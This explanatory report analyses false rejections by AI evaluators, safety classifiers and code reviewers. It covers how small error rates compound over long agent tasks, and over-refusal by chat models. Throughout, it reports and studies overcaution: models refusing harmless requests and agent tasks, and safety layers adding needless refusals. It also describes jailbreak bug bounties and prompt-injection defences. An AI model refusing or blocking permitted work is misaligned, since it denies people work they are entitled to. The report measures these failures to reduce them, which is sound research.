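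Fixed test suites can also reject correct code. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software problems for testing coding models, found tests that do this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports that in one study 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected even the reference fix. Adding more tests does not reliably fix the problem. In another of the studies, about 15% of a model's programs passed the original MBPP tests but failed a larger suite, and inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong.

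### Evaluators that lean towards accepting

Not all AI evaluators are too strict. Gupta and Joshi's review finds that whether a checker errs more by rejecting good answers or by accepting bad ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Most of the checkers in the review score a model's answers during training, and a later section covers the effects of their errors there. Checkers that compare a final answer with a key by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting, because they treat equivalent answers such as "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In an audit of 226,000 answers that such rules had rejected, 38.5% were correct.

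Language models that act as judges wrongly accept work more often than they wrongly reject it. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, one model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. Some judges even approve a response that is just a single punctuation mark. But a lenient judge can still reject a lot of good work. Any judge that is bad at telling good work from bad will often make both errors, whether it is lenient or strict. The same model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers, while the rule-based checker rejected only 10.4%.

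Although AI evaluators tend to err toward accepting wrong answers, some err toward rejecting correct ones. In one study, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (a model trained to score answers so that another model can learn from the scores), accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. It would look like an excellent evaluator to a user who cares only about false acceptances.

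Averages can also hide which good work gets rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge working without an answer key had a false rejection rate of 0.6% on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest. If this pattern is general, an evaluator that seems reliable on routine work will reject much of the correct work on the hardest problems, where a correct answer is often most valuable and a person would find it hardest to overrule the evaluator.

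Instructions can make a weak judge too strict or too lenient. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small language models that compared two other models' solutions with a reference answer. When they told Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to be strict and let it reason at length, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7%, which they attribute to the model second-guessing correct answers. When they limited its answer to ten tokens (words or parts of words), the same instruction lowered its accuracy by less than two points. An instruction to be lenient made Llama 3.1 8B accept more wrong answers, and its accuracy fell by ten points. Neither instruction had much effect on the stronger Qwen3-14B. An operator who writes "be strict" into a prompt may therefore get a slightly more careful evaluator or a much worse one, depending on the model.

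The evidence an evaluator receives matters as much as its instructions. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had four models check whether technical standards for the internet were still in force on a given date. For 24 citations of standards that newer ones had replaced, they supplied an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as current. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 1 of the 24 with this record, and 23 when it had only the titles, dates and summaries of the two standards. A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the catches, but it also brought back false rejections of standards that a newer document had only updated.

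When the judges had no record to consult, every valid standard they wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as a newer one. They seem to have taken the similar title as evidence that the older standard had been replaced. In an earlier trial, a model with 32 billion parameters made a cruder mistake. It flagged almost every old citation, even when the date in question fell before the replacement existed. That model would have scored well on any test that contained only outdated citations.

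### Rates from products in use

The companies' own figures are low by comparison. Anthropic ran Claude Code's two-stage command classifier on 10,000 tool calls from internal use and reported that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewing agent for Codex rejected 0.9% of the requests that users had approved themselves.

Part of the gap between these rates and the experimental ones is real. A coding agent's commands are mostly routine, and the checker blocks one only if it finds a reason to. In the experiments, half of the work was faulty by design, the faulty and correct versions closely resembled each other, and the evaluator had to confirm that every requirement was met. The companies also tune their evaluators for one job, while the researchers mostly used general models with a simple prompt. The experimental results are therefore no reason to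 expect Claude Code to block a quarter of all harmless commands, nor is a 0.4% rate on commands a reason to expect a similar rate from a model that reviews code or checks a report.

The rest of the gap may come from the labels. In the Codex figure, a request counts as acceptable if the user approved it, but people approve nearly everything, including most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Some of the approved requests were therefore probably unsafe, and rejecting those would be correct even though the figure counts it as an error.

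Suppose a reviewer approves 99.1% of 10,000 requests that users also approved, and rejects the other 90. If 60 of the 10,000 were in fact unsafe and the reviewer caught 50 of them, only 40 of its rejections were false. Its actual false rejection rate is 40 out of 9,940 acceptable requests, or 0.4%, rather than the 0.9% found by counting all 90 rejections as false.

The labels can also make an evaluator look better than it is. The calculation leaves out requests that users turned down, though some of them were harmless and the reviewer may have rejected those too. A reviewer that approved every request, including the dangerous ones, would score 100% on this measure. Agreement with users is a useful measure of how often a reviewer will annoy them, but a much weaker measure of how often it is wrong.

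Anthropic's figure depends just as much on how someone decided which calls were harmless. If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, a rate of 0.4% means about 40 were wrongly blocked. Reclassifying ten of those blocks as justified would lower the rate to 0.3%, and finding ten more mistakes among the blocks Anthropic counted as correct would raise it to 0.5%. Both rates are small, but the difference between them adds up over a long task.

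### Who decides that a rejection was false?

Every false rejection rate compares the evaluator's verdicts with reference verdicts, which may themselves be wrong. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) show this most clearly in *Eval-Pair Matrix*. They took questions with supporting passages, changed one fact in the passages, and had three language models answer from the altered text. The same three models then judged the answers against the original passages, without knowing what had changed. If a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the planted error, the flag counted as a false alarm under the automatic labels.

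By that label, the judges looked badly overcautious in places. Among answers that avoided the planted error, they flagged about 35% of those that declined to give a definite reply and about 90% of those that pointed out conflicting evidence. A person reviewed 25 of the apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

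One answer, for instance, avoided the planted claim but credited the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, with an accounting rule that comes from another body. The judge had been told to flag any factual error, so it flagged this one. The label recorded only whether the answer had repeated the planted claim.

This does not show that false alarms are rare in general. When a reviewer finds none in a sample of *n*, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which is 12% here. Selvam and Ghosh chose the cases to explain the pattern, not to estimate its frequency, and only one person reviewed them. Still, at least 24 of the 25 cases counted as false alarms in this sample were not false alarms.

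Reference answers and official tests also have errors. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and discarded 45 because the original checkers or answer keys were defective. Five of those had answer keys that contradicted the task's own rules on default settings, so a checker could be marked wrong for following the instructions. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers collected a model's "wrong" answers to use as deliberately bad training data. Of those answers, 16.4% were right.

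It isn't always clear whether a rejection is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant tasks with labelled reviews, nearly half of the false rejections cited a genuine complaint about the recommended restaurant. The researchers count these as mistakes because the restaurant met all the criteria in their data, but someone planning a dinner might agree with the evaluator. A false rejection rate therefore partly measures how much the evaluator's standards differ from those used to decide which rejections are false.

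This objection applies less to Jin and Chen's results, because a claim that a program gives the wrong output is either true or false. It is strongest for judgments of quality and risk, where organisations most often want an AI evaluator to hold a veto. Selvam and Ghosh recommend that a person sort apparent false alarms into genuine false alarms, labelling mistakes and correct detections of some other error before anyone reports a false alarm rate.

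Auditing a product in use need not take much work. When bad work is rare, nearly all work is good, so an auditor can estimate the false rejection rate fairly well by reviewing only the rejections and dividing the number of false ones by the total number of decisions. At the rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report, 10,000 decisions would produce roughly a hundred rejections to review. The reviewer should answer the same question as the evaluator, with at least as much evidence, and should not be the user whose request the evaluator blocked.

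## How does a small rate of false rejection turn into lost work?

A false rejection rate applies to single decisions, but people measure the damage in unfinished tasks, late releases and abandoned changes. One task can involve hundreds of decisions, several evaluators and repeated attempts. Depending on how these combine, a small false rejection rate can interrupt most long tasks or have almost no effect.

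The four calculations below assume that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong rejection doesn't change the chance of the next. Real errors often cluster, which changes three of the four results.

### Long tasks

Anthropic measured a false rejection rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's command classifier. If an agent takes *n* harmless actions that an evaluator checks, and *f* is the false rejection rate, the probability of at least one false rejection is

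1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) likewise defines a monitor's false alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. The table gives the result for several rates and task lengths.

| False rejection rate per action | 20 checked actions | 100 checked actions | 500 checked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.4% | 8% | 33% | 87% |
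| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At a false block rate of 0.4% per action, a task with 100 checked actions has a one in three chance of at least one false block, and the chance reaches one half at about 173 actions. Small errors in measuring the rate also have a larger effect on longer tasks. Over 100 actions, a true rate of 0.3% gives a 26% chance of at least one false block, and a true rate of 0.5% gives 39%.

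The same growth affects evaluators that read reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had language models look for errors in solutions to hard physics problems. In one version of the test, the model saw the solution one step at a time, and flagging any step counted as rejecting the whole solution. The researchers reported this version separately, partly because its false alarm rate rises with the number of steps.

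Only checked actions count towards *n*, so an agent that stays inside its sandbox gives the evaluator few chances to be wrong. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 reached the reviewer. At that rate, an agent would take about 1,400 actions before the reviewer had checked 100.

The amount of work lost also depends on what happens after a false block, not only on the probability of getting one. The expected number of false blocks is *n* × *f*, which is 0.4 for 100 actions and 2 for 500. If each block leads to a single retry, as Anthropic says it usually does, a 500-action task needs two retries on average. If each block ends the session, 87% of such tasks never finish. A company therefore can't judge whether a 0.4% error rate is acceptable until it knows what its agents do after a block.

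Agents do not always recover from a rejection. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a set of 15 guardrails added to a coding agent. Reviewers compared runs with and without the guardrails and found 129 in which they improved safety and 32 in which they had some adverse effect. In 55 runs, the agent left harmless work undone because of the intervention, though it could have completed that work separately. The guardrails had also made 29 of those 55 runs safer. Even a justified rejection can therefore lead to lost work if the agent drops the rest of the task along with the blocked action.

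### Several gates

Organisations often put checks one after another. A code change might have to pass a security reviewer, a style reviewer and a test checker, any of which can stop it. If each wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, of good changes pass all three, and about 14% are wrongly stopped.

Each team may regard its own 5% as tolerable, and nobody may be responsible for the combined 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each of the three gates could wrongly reject no more than about 1.7%. With seven gates at 5% each, the loss would be about 30%. Cloudflare avoids this compounding by having its seven specialised agents pass their findings to a coordinating model, which makes one decision, so no agent can block a change by itself.

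### Rare faults

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is bad, and an evaluator stops 83% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of good ones. The evaluator's rates match Anthropic's early tests of its command classifier, but the 1 in 1,000 is invented. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are bad, and the evaluator stops 83 of them. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 good actions. Only 83 of its roughly 483 rejections are correct, a precision of about 17%.

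Catching more bad actions would barely raise the evaluator's precision, the share of its rejections that are correct. Anthropic's 83% catch rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%, but precision would stay between 15% and 19%. Even an evaluator that caught every bad action would be right in only 20% of its rejections. Precision depends far more on how common bad actions are. If 1 action in 100 is bad, it rises to 68%, and if 1 in 10,000 is bad, it falls to 2%. As agents make fewer dangerous mistakes, the precision of an unchanged evaluator will fall.

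The evaluator makes about 4.8 wrong rejections for every correct one, so it is still worth having if a bad action does more than 4.8 times as much harm as a false block. A leaked password easily does more harm than five retries, but the case for the evaluator is weaker if a false block wastes a whole night of an agent's work.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for simulated robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A monitor watched each attempt at a task and raised an alarm if it seemed to be failing, after which the robot was to reset and start again. Stopping an attempt saves time if it would have failed, but if it would have succeeded, the robot has to reset and make another attempt, which may itself fail.

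Let *p* be the share of attempts that fail, *d* the share of failures that the monitor stops, *S* the saving from stopping one early and *L* the cost of stopping a good attempt. The highest false rejection rate at which the monitor still pays for itself is

*f*\* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*dS* / *L*).

In one set of tests, 66 of 481 attempts failed, or about 0.16 failures for each success. If a false alarm wastes five times as much as an early stop saves, a monitor that catches every failure saves more than it wastes only if it wrongly stops less than about 3% of good attempts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the losses measured in their main tests to put the limit between 2.0% and 3.3%, even for an ideal monitor that recognises every failure immediately.

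A real monitor tuned for a 5% false alarm rate raised the cost of each completed task by about 8% of the cost of a reset, compared with using no monitor. The usual measures of accuracy and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 comparisons based on cost favoured acting on the alarms over ignoring them. These costs include only time and resets. A risk that the robot might break something or injure someone would justify many more false alarms.

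### Retries

If a rejection is a random error, trying again can correct it. Suppose an evaluator rejects good work 10% of the time and bad work 83% of the time, and decides independently on each attempt. One acceptance is enough, so each extra attempt lowers the chance of losing good work but raises the chance of accepting bad work.

| Attempts allowed | Good work lost | Bad work let through |
|---|---|---|
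| 1 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 1% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 43% |
| 10 | almost none | 84% |

Allowing three attempts instead of one nearly eliminates the loss of good work but lets through two and a half times as much bad work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much bad work there is. With 960 good changes and 40 bad ones, the extra attempts save 95 good changes and admit about 10 more bad ones. In that case, the organisation gains if accepting a bad change is less than about nine times as harmful as losing a good one.

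The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally persistent. An honest author may give up after one rejection, while an attacker keeps rewording the request. In that case, retries let through more bad work but recover very little of the good work that was wrongly rejected.

Real agents usually change something before they try again, which may or may not improve the second attempt. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares guardrails for simulated household robots. Some end the task when they find a dangerous plan, and others tell the robot what was wrong so it can replan. Wang and colleagues note that replanning can save useful work that ending the task would lose, but that it adds delay and may still produce an unsafe plan after several attempts.

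### When errors cluster

Retries depend most heavily on errors being independent from one attempt to the next. They can't get good work past a checker that rejects every submission, and such checkers made most of the false rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed.

Retrying recovers much less good work when false rejections are concentrated in certain tasks, but it still lets through almost as much bad work. Suppose the same evaluator rejects 10% of good work, and nine-tenths of those rejections come from tasks on which it rejects every submission. Three attempts then reduce the loss from 10% to about 9%, instead of 0.1%. If bad work is spread evenly over the same tasks, the share of it that gets through still rises from 17% to about 42%.

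When false blocks cluster, a few long tasks take most of the damage. A rate of 0.4% over fifty tasks of 100 actions each means about 20 false blocks. If the errors are independent, roughly a third of the tasks get at least one. But all 20 could also fall on a single task, in which case the other 49 run without interruption and that one probably never finishes. The average rate is the same in both cases. Three false blocks in a row suggest that the errors are not independent, because independent errors at 0.4% would block any given three consecutive actions only about once in 16 million times. If good work repeatedly receives three consecutive blocks, the cause is almost certainly something about the task.

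When work must pass several gates, less good work is lost if the gates wrongly reject the same pieces. Three gates that each have a 5% false rejection rate stop 5% of good work in total if their false rejections overlap completely, and 15% if they never overlap. But gates that wrongly reject the same work probably also miss the same faults, in which case the second and third gates add little protection.

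Evaluators can agree on a false rejection because they share a source of information. Yeadon and colleagues showed seven models 50 physics solutions that contained no errors, along with a reference answer labelled as known to be correct. When the researchers replaced the true reference answer with a false one, the share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and it rose for every model. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model also claimed to have found an error in a step of the reasoning. An author who took that criticism seriously would waste time repairing a correct step, and if the author consulted another of the seven models, it would often reject the solution too.

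False reference answers also occur in real benchmarks. The problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of very hard questions. The researchers closely reviewed 99 of them and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or made no physical sense.

The calculation for rare faults does not require false blocks to be independent of one another. It uses only the average rates, so precision stays at 17% whether the false blocks are scattered or concentrated in a few tasks.

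### Denials and waiting in coding agents

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's Codex snapshot, the coding agent continued by a safer path after four of the reviewing agent's seven denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. They present the snapshot as an illustration and note that the proportions depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox settings. They do not say how many of the denials were mistaken, but even if all seven were, the reviewer's errors forced only three pauses in 10,000 actions.

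Seven cases are too few to establish a recovery rate, but they can illustrate how recovery reduces waiting. Suppose that three in seven false blocks make an agent wait for its user, and that false blocks occur independently at Anthropic's rate of 0.4%. A task with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false block, but a 16% chance of at least one wait. With 500 checked actions, the chance of a wait would rise to 58%.

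The same snapshot shows why companies find AI evaluators attractive despite such errors. Under manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted the user. At ten seconds each, answering them would take two hours. If the user took five minutes to notice each one, the agent would also stand idle for 60 hours. Three pauses of the same length would total 15 minutes.

Waiting for a person's approval delays every request, including the harmless ones, while a false rejection affects only the work that the evaluator gets wrong. A company that replaces human approval with an AI evaluator removes most of the delay but adds some false rejections. Its productivity can therefore rise considerably even if the evaluator rejects a lot of good work, so the gain is a poor measure of how much work is lost to false rejections.

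The available productivity figures don't show how much work is lost to false rejections. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. The figure doesn't come from a randomised trial, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison. People who choose auto mode may already use Claude Code more heavily than their colleagues, and more pull requests need not mean a proportionate increase in useful software. Even if auto mode caused the whole 25% increase, that would be a net figure, so it wouldn't show whether false rejections had reduced output by 0.1% or 5%.

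In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. She also describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. A permission prompt at 10.05 p.m., or a false rejection that made the agent stop and ask him a question, could have wasted nearly the whole night. How much work is lost to a denial therefore depends partly on whether anyone is there to answer.

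At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial by auto mode. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but false rejections alone could produce the same figure. At a false rejection rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions, all harmless, has a 10% chance of at least one block. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that auto mode had been right to stop him. This is some evidence that the denials were correct, but it comes from one user in an article by the company that sells the product. Reading a sample of the denied actions would be a better way to find out whether the denials were correct than counting them.

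### Delay and abandonment in code review

Independent researchers have studied AI code reviewers in use, but mostly ones that comment on changes and can't block them. Their findings suggest that people can spend substantial time dealing with an evaluator's objections even when it has no veto.

Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, examined three software projects at Beko, a home appliance maker, before and after the company introduced a reviewer based on GPT-4. The average time to close a pull request rose 42%, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Closing times rose by about two-thirds in one project and by half in another, but fell by almost half in the third, from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes.

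Much of the extra time probably went on useful corrections. Developers marked 73.8% of the reviewer's comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. They marked 21.3% as "won't fix", a label for comments that were faulty or impossible to act on, and set aside the remaining 5% or so for other reasons. With an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, almost one comment per request went unused. Developers had to read these comments too and, under a policy introduced in May 2024, label them before they could close the request. That gave the reviewer a very weak veto, which the request's author could lift by choosing a label.

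One developer complained that each fix set off a new review and that the later comments were often redundant. If an evaluator examines the whole change again after every fix, it can raise a new mistaken objection each time, so an author who complies may get more work instead of an approval. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, another attempt could only improve an author's chances.

The study compares one period with another, so other changes at Beko, such as the summer holidays the researchers mention, may explain part of the delay. Several of the researchers work for the company, and the model is several generations old. The developers' impressions did not reliably match the recorded times. Ten thought the tool had sped up development, and only three thought it had slowed it down. Anthropic's customer accounts of faster work deserve the same caution.

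In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied 4,532 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests written by coding agents. All of them had comments from automated reviewers. Requests with more comments took longer to merge, although the correlation was weak (0.19, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together). Their comments also tended to be less relevant. Large or difficult changes are likely to attract more comments and take longer anyway, so the comments may not have caused the delay. The study also measured time only for requests that developers eventually merged, which leaves out abandoned work.

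In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied how often developers abandon pull requests, closing them without merging. Developers merged 45.2% and abandoned 34.9% of the 281 requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% and 21.6% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The rest were still open. The researchers read the comments on the 98 abandoned requests in the first group. In 60% of these requests, fewer than about a third of the comments raised a substantial problem such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance. They conclude that noisy feedback contributes substantially to abandonment.

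Their evidence that noisy comments drove developers away is weak. They did not measure noise in merged requests, so we can't tell whether abandoned ones had more. Requests that no person commented on may also have been abandoned because nobody wanted them. The results for requests with both automated and human reviewers favour this second explanation. Where automated reviewers outnumbered human ones, developers closed only 14.5% of requests without merging them, a lower share than when people reviewed alone. If noisy comments were driving developers away, those requests should have done badly too.

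## What does over-refusal by chat models show about systems trained to say no?

The evidence on AI code reviewers is recent and limited, but researchers have spent several years measuring a similar error in chat models. A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a stuck process might get a warning about violence instead of the command.

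Chat models over-refuse partly because training tends to penalise a harmful answer more heavily than a needless refusal. The best strategy for the model is then to decline anything above a low probability of harm, as it is for an evaluator whose designers penalise false acceptances heavily. Tests can reinforce over-refusal. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) rated the harmfulness of answers from several families of models on a scale that put refusals in the lowest category, so a model that declined everything would have had a perfect score. Claude models refused most often, which helped to keep their harm ratings low. A developer who used such a scale as the only training target would reward refusal.

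Models also over-refuse because they learn to associate harm with surface features that often accompany it, such as alarming words. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 training requests that mention explosives are harmful. A model that relies only on that word will treat a mining engineer's question as 90% likely to be harmful and decline it. It needs enough harmless examples to learn how the engineer's question differs from a bomb-maker's.

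*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that training a model to be harmless may bias a classifier built from it. The researchers trained Anthropic's first classifiers of that name on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Classifiers that started from a raw model worked better than ones that started from a model already trained to be harmless. The researchers suspect that the earlier training had left biases, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because a model with further training to be helpful regardless of harm also made a worse starting point than the raw one.

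Adding the harmless examples generated from the list of permitted content improved the classifiers' resistance to attack by more than 40%. This helped because the researchers set the threshold by how many harmless requests the classifier wrongly flagged, so a classifier that made fewer of those mistakes could use a stricter threshold.

Some false rejections came from the rules themselves. The instructions required the classifier to flag any conversation in which a user taught the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, because attackers use codes to hide their requests. A novelist who taught the model a language invented for a fictional people would also have been blocked.

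### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful. The best-known early set is XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest to test a small open model. It counts refusals of the safe prompts as over-refusal and reports refusals of the unsafe ones separately. Both kinds of prompt are needed because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the safe ones. OR-Bench, a 2024 collection by Cui and colleagues, serves the same purpose. Sharma and colleagues used it to set their thresholds so that the classifiers would add at most five percentage points to the refusal rate on its prompts.

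*RefusalBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, put 141 prompts to 19 models about biological research, a field where dangerous and legitimate requests are hard to tell apart. It argues that the refusal rate alone ranks the models wrongly. Two models could each refuse 30 of the 141 prompts, but if one refused the 30 closest to weapons work and the other refused almost at random, the first would be much better at identifying dangerous requests.

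The benchmark has a separate set of 15 prompts with no defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose, to check that models can still refuse when they should. Each model gets each prompt five times, and a well-aligned one should refuse at least 95% of the time. That allows only three failures in 75 responses, so a model that answers even one of the prompts all five times falls short. This set can identify a lax model, but it is too small to rank the others precisely.

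Counting refusals is error-prone. For the control prompts, *RefusalBench* used a program that searches the first 600 characters of a reply for strong refusal phrases. *Enmo Safety* (2026) compared a different detector, which also read only the opening, with a language model's judgment of the same 410 replies. The two methods agreed on only 52.2% of the replies, largely because the detector missed refusals phrased as a change of subject. A benchmark that relies on stock phrases can therefore make a model look more helpful than it is, especially if the model declines politely.

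Recent results are mixed. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than the versions they replaced. But *Enmo Safety* found high refusal rates when models act as agents. One of Anthropic's small Haiku models refused 42.3% of harmless agent tasks with no added safeguards, and 61.5% inside the safety layer the study tested.

Refusing more often doesn't necessarily make a system safer, and here the extra refusals added little protection. The layer stopped all prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), which had succeeded 14% of the time without it. But spotlighting, a much simpler technique that marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, also stopped them all and caused the fewest needless refusals. With OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the full layer raised the success rate of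 harmful requests from zero to 3.3%. The test used only 25 new items from each benchmark, run twice, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented case of a company reducing over-refusal. Sharma and colleagues built the first prototype to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of trying. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Few ordinary conversations concern weapons of mass destruction, so nearly all of those refusals must have been false rejections.

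An improved version covering the same weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the attacks that people had devised against the prototype. Raising the threshold alone would have let more attacks through, so the improvement must have come largely from distinguishing attacks from harmless requests more accurately. The comparison somewhat favors the new version, because nobody had designed those attacks to beat it.

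Anthropic's most publicised figure, a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, comes from a narrower system that blocked only help with chemical weapons. It is based on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Running the classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

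In a sample of 1,000 conversations about chemistry, the same classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model had not refused, about nine times the rate for general traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, which are at graduate level. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while stopping as many attacks. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the classifier had trouble understanding advanced chemistry.

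Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It is the system introduced at the start, which pairs a low-compute probe with a stronger classifier. They tested it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", which records a system's verdicts without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The table compares it with earlier designs. Compute is relative to the previous generation, and a serious vulnerability is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

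| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the previous design. They also compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of almost 90%, but that figure comes from a system with different rules and thresholds. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs developed in between, and its main advantage over them is that it needs much less compute. It also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities,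 but that rate is based on a single discovery, and one more would have doubled it.

These rates include correct refusals, so the system wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic. That figure is an average, and scientists' requests may be wrongly refused more often, since the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

A classifier that reads an answer while the model is writing it makes a new judgment at every token, and one false alarm is enough to cut the answer off, a problem that long agent tasks also have. To prevent it, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on its average score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a block. They also penalised confident false alarms especially heavily in training. A system trained to say no can thus learn to make fewer needless refusals if its developers penalise those as well as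 missed attacks.

### How far the comparison with a veto holds

An evaluator with a veto can make mistakes for the same reasons as a chat model. Its developers are likely to penalise false acceptances more heavily than false rejections because those are the errors people notice. It can also reject harmless work because it resembles something dangerous, as when hosted models refused to analyse the log of the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases, the burden falls on people whose legitimate work looks like misuse, such as chemists, biologists and security staff.

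A chat user who gets a refusal knows about it at once and can rephrase the question, try another model or complain. Anthropic could not have overlooked a prototype that refused 44% of traffic. But the person affected by a veto inside a chain of agents may not see it, because another program receives the verdict and drops or rewrites the work.

A veto can also discard finished work, whereas a refusal usually comes before any work is done, when the user has spent perhaps a minute writing the request. Classifiers that stop an answer partway cause a loss somewhere in between, since the user has a fragment and knows the rest is missing.

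Over-refusal is also easier to measure than false rejection by an evaluator. Researchers can write 250 harmless prompts in advance and know that any refusal is a mistake, but someone has to examine a finished piece of software to find out whether an evaluator was wrong to reject it.

### When verdicts train other models

Many evaluators judge work to train the model that produced it. In a common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times and a checker gives every attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. A false rejection during training does little harm by itself, because nobody needed that answer, but it can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

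OpenAI's Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that training-time checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, and that it is acceptable for them to be over-sensitive. These checks can use extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess what the programmer wanted. They think a reviewer for human programmers needs the opposite priorities, and that using one system for both jobs risks failure in both. They also warn that a model trained too hard to pass its checks may learn to produce "overly cautious or stylised outputs".

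How a false rejection affects learning depends on the other attempts at the same problem. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the calculation for four attempts at one problem.

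| Correct attempts | Accurate checker | Checker that wrongly rejects one correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | Correct: +1.73; wrong: −0.58 | All four: 0 |
| Two of four | Correct: +1; wrong: −1 | Accepted correct: +1.73; rejected correct: −0.58; wrong: −0.58 |

If the only correct attempt is rejected, all four attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. If another correct attempt is accepted, training still favours that one but pushes the model away from the rejected answer as if it were wrong. The first effect is greatest on hard problems, because the model makes few correct attempts at them.

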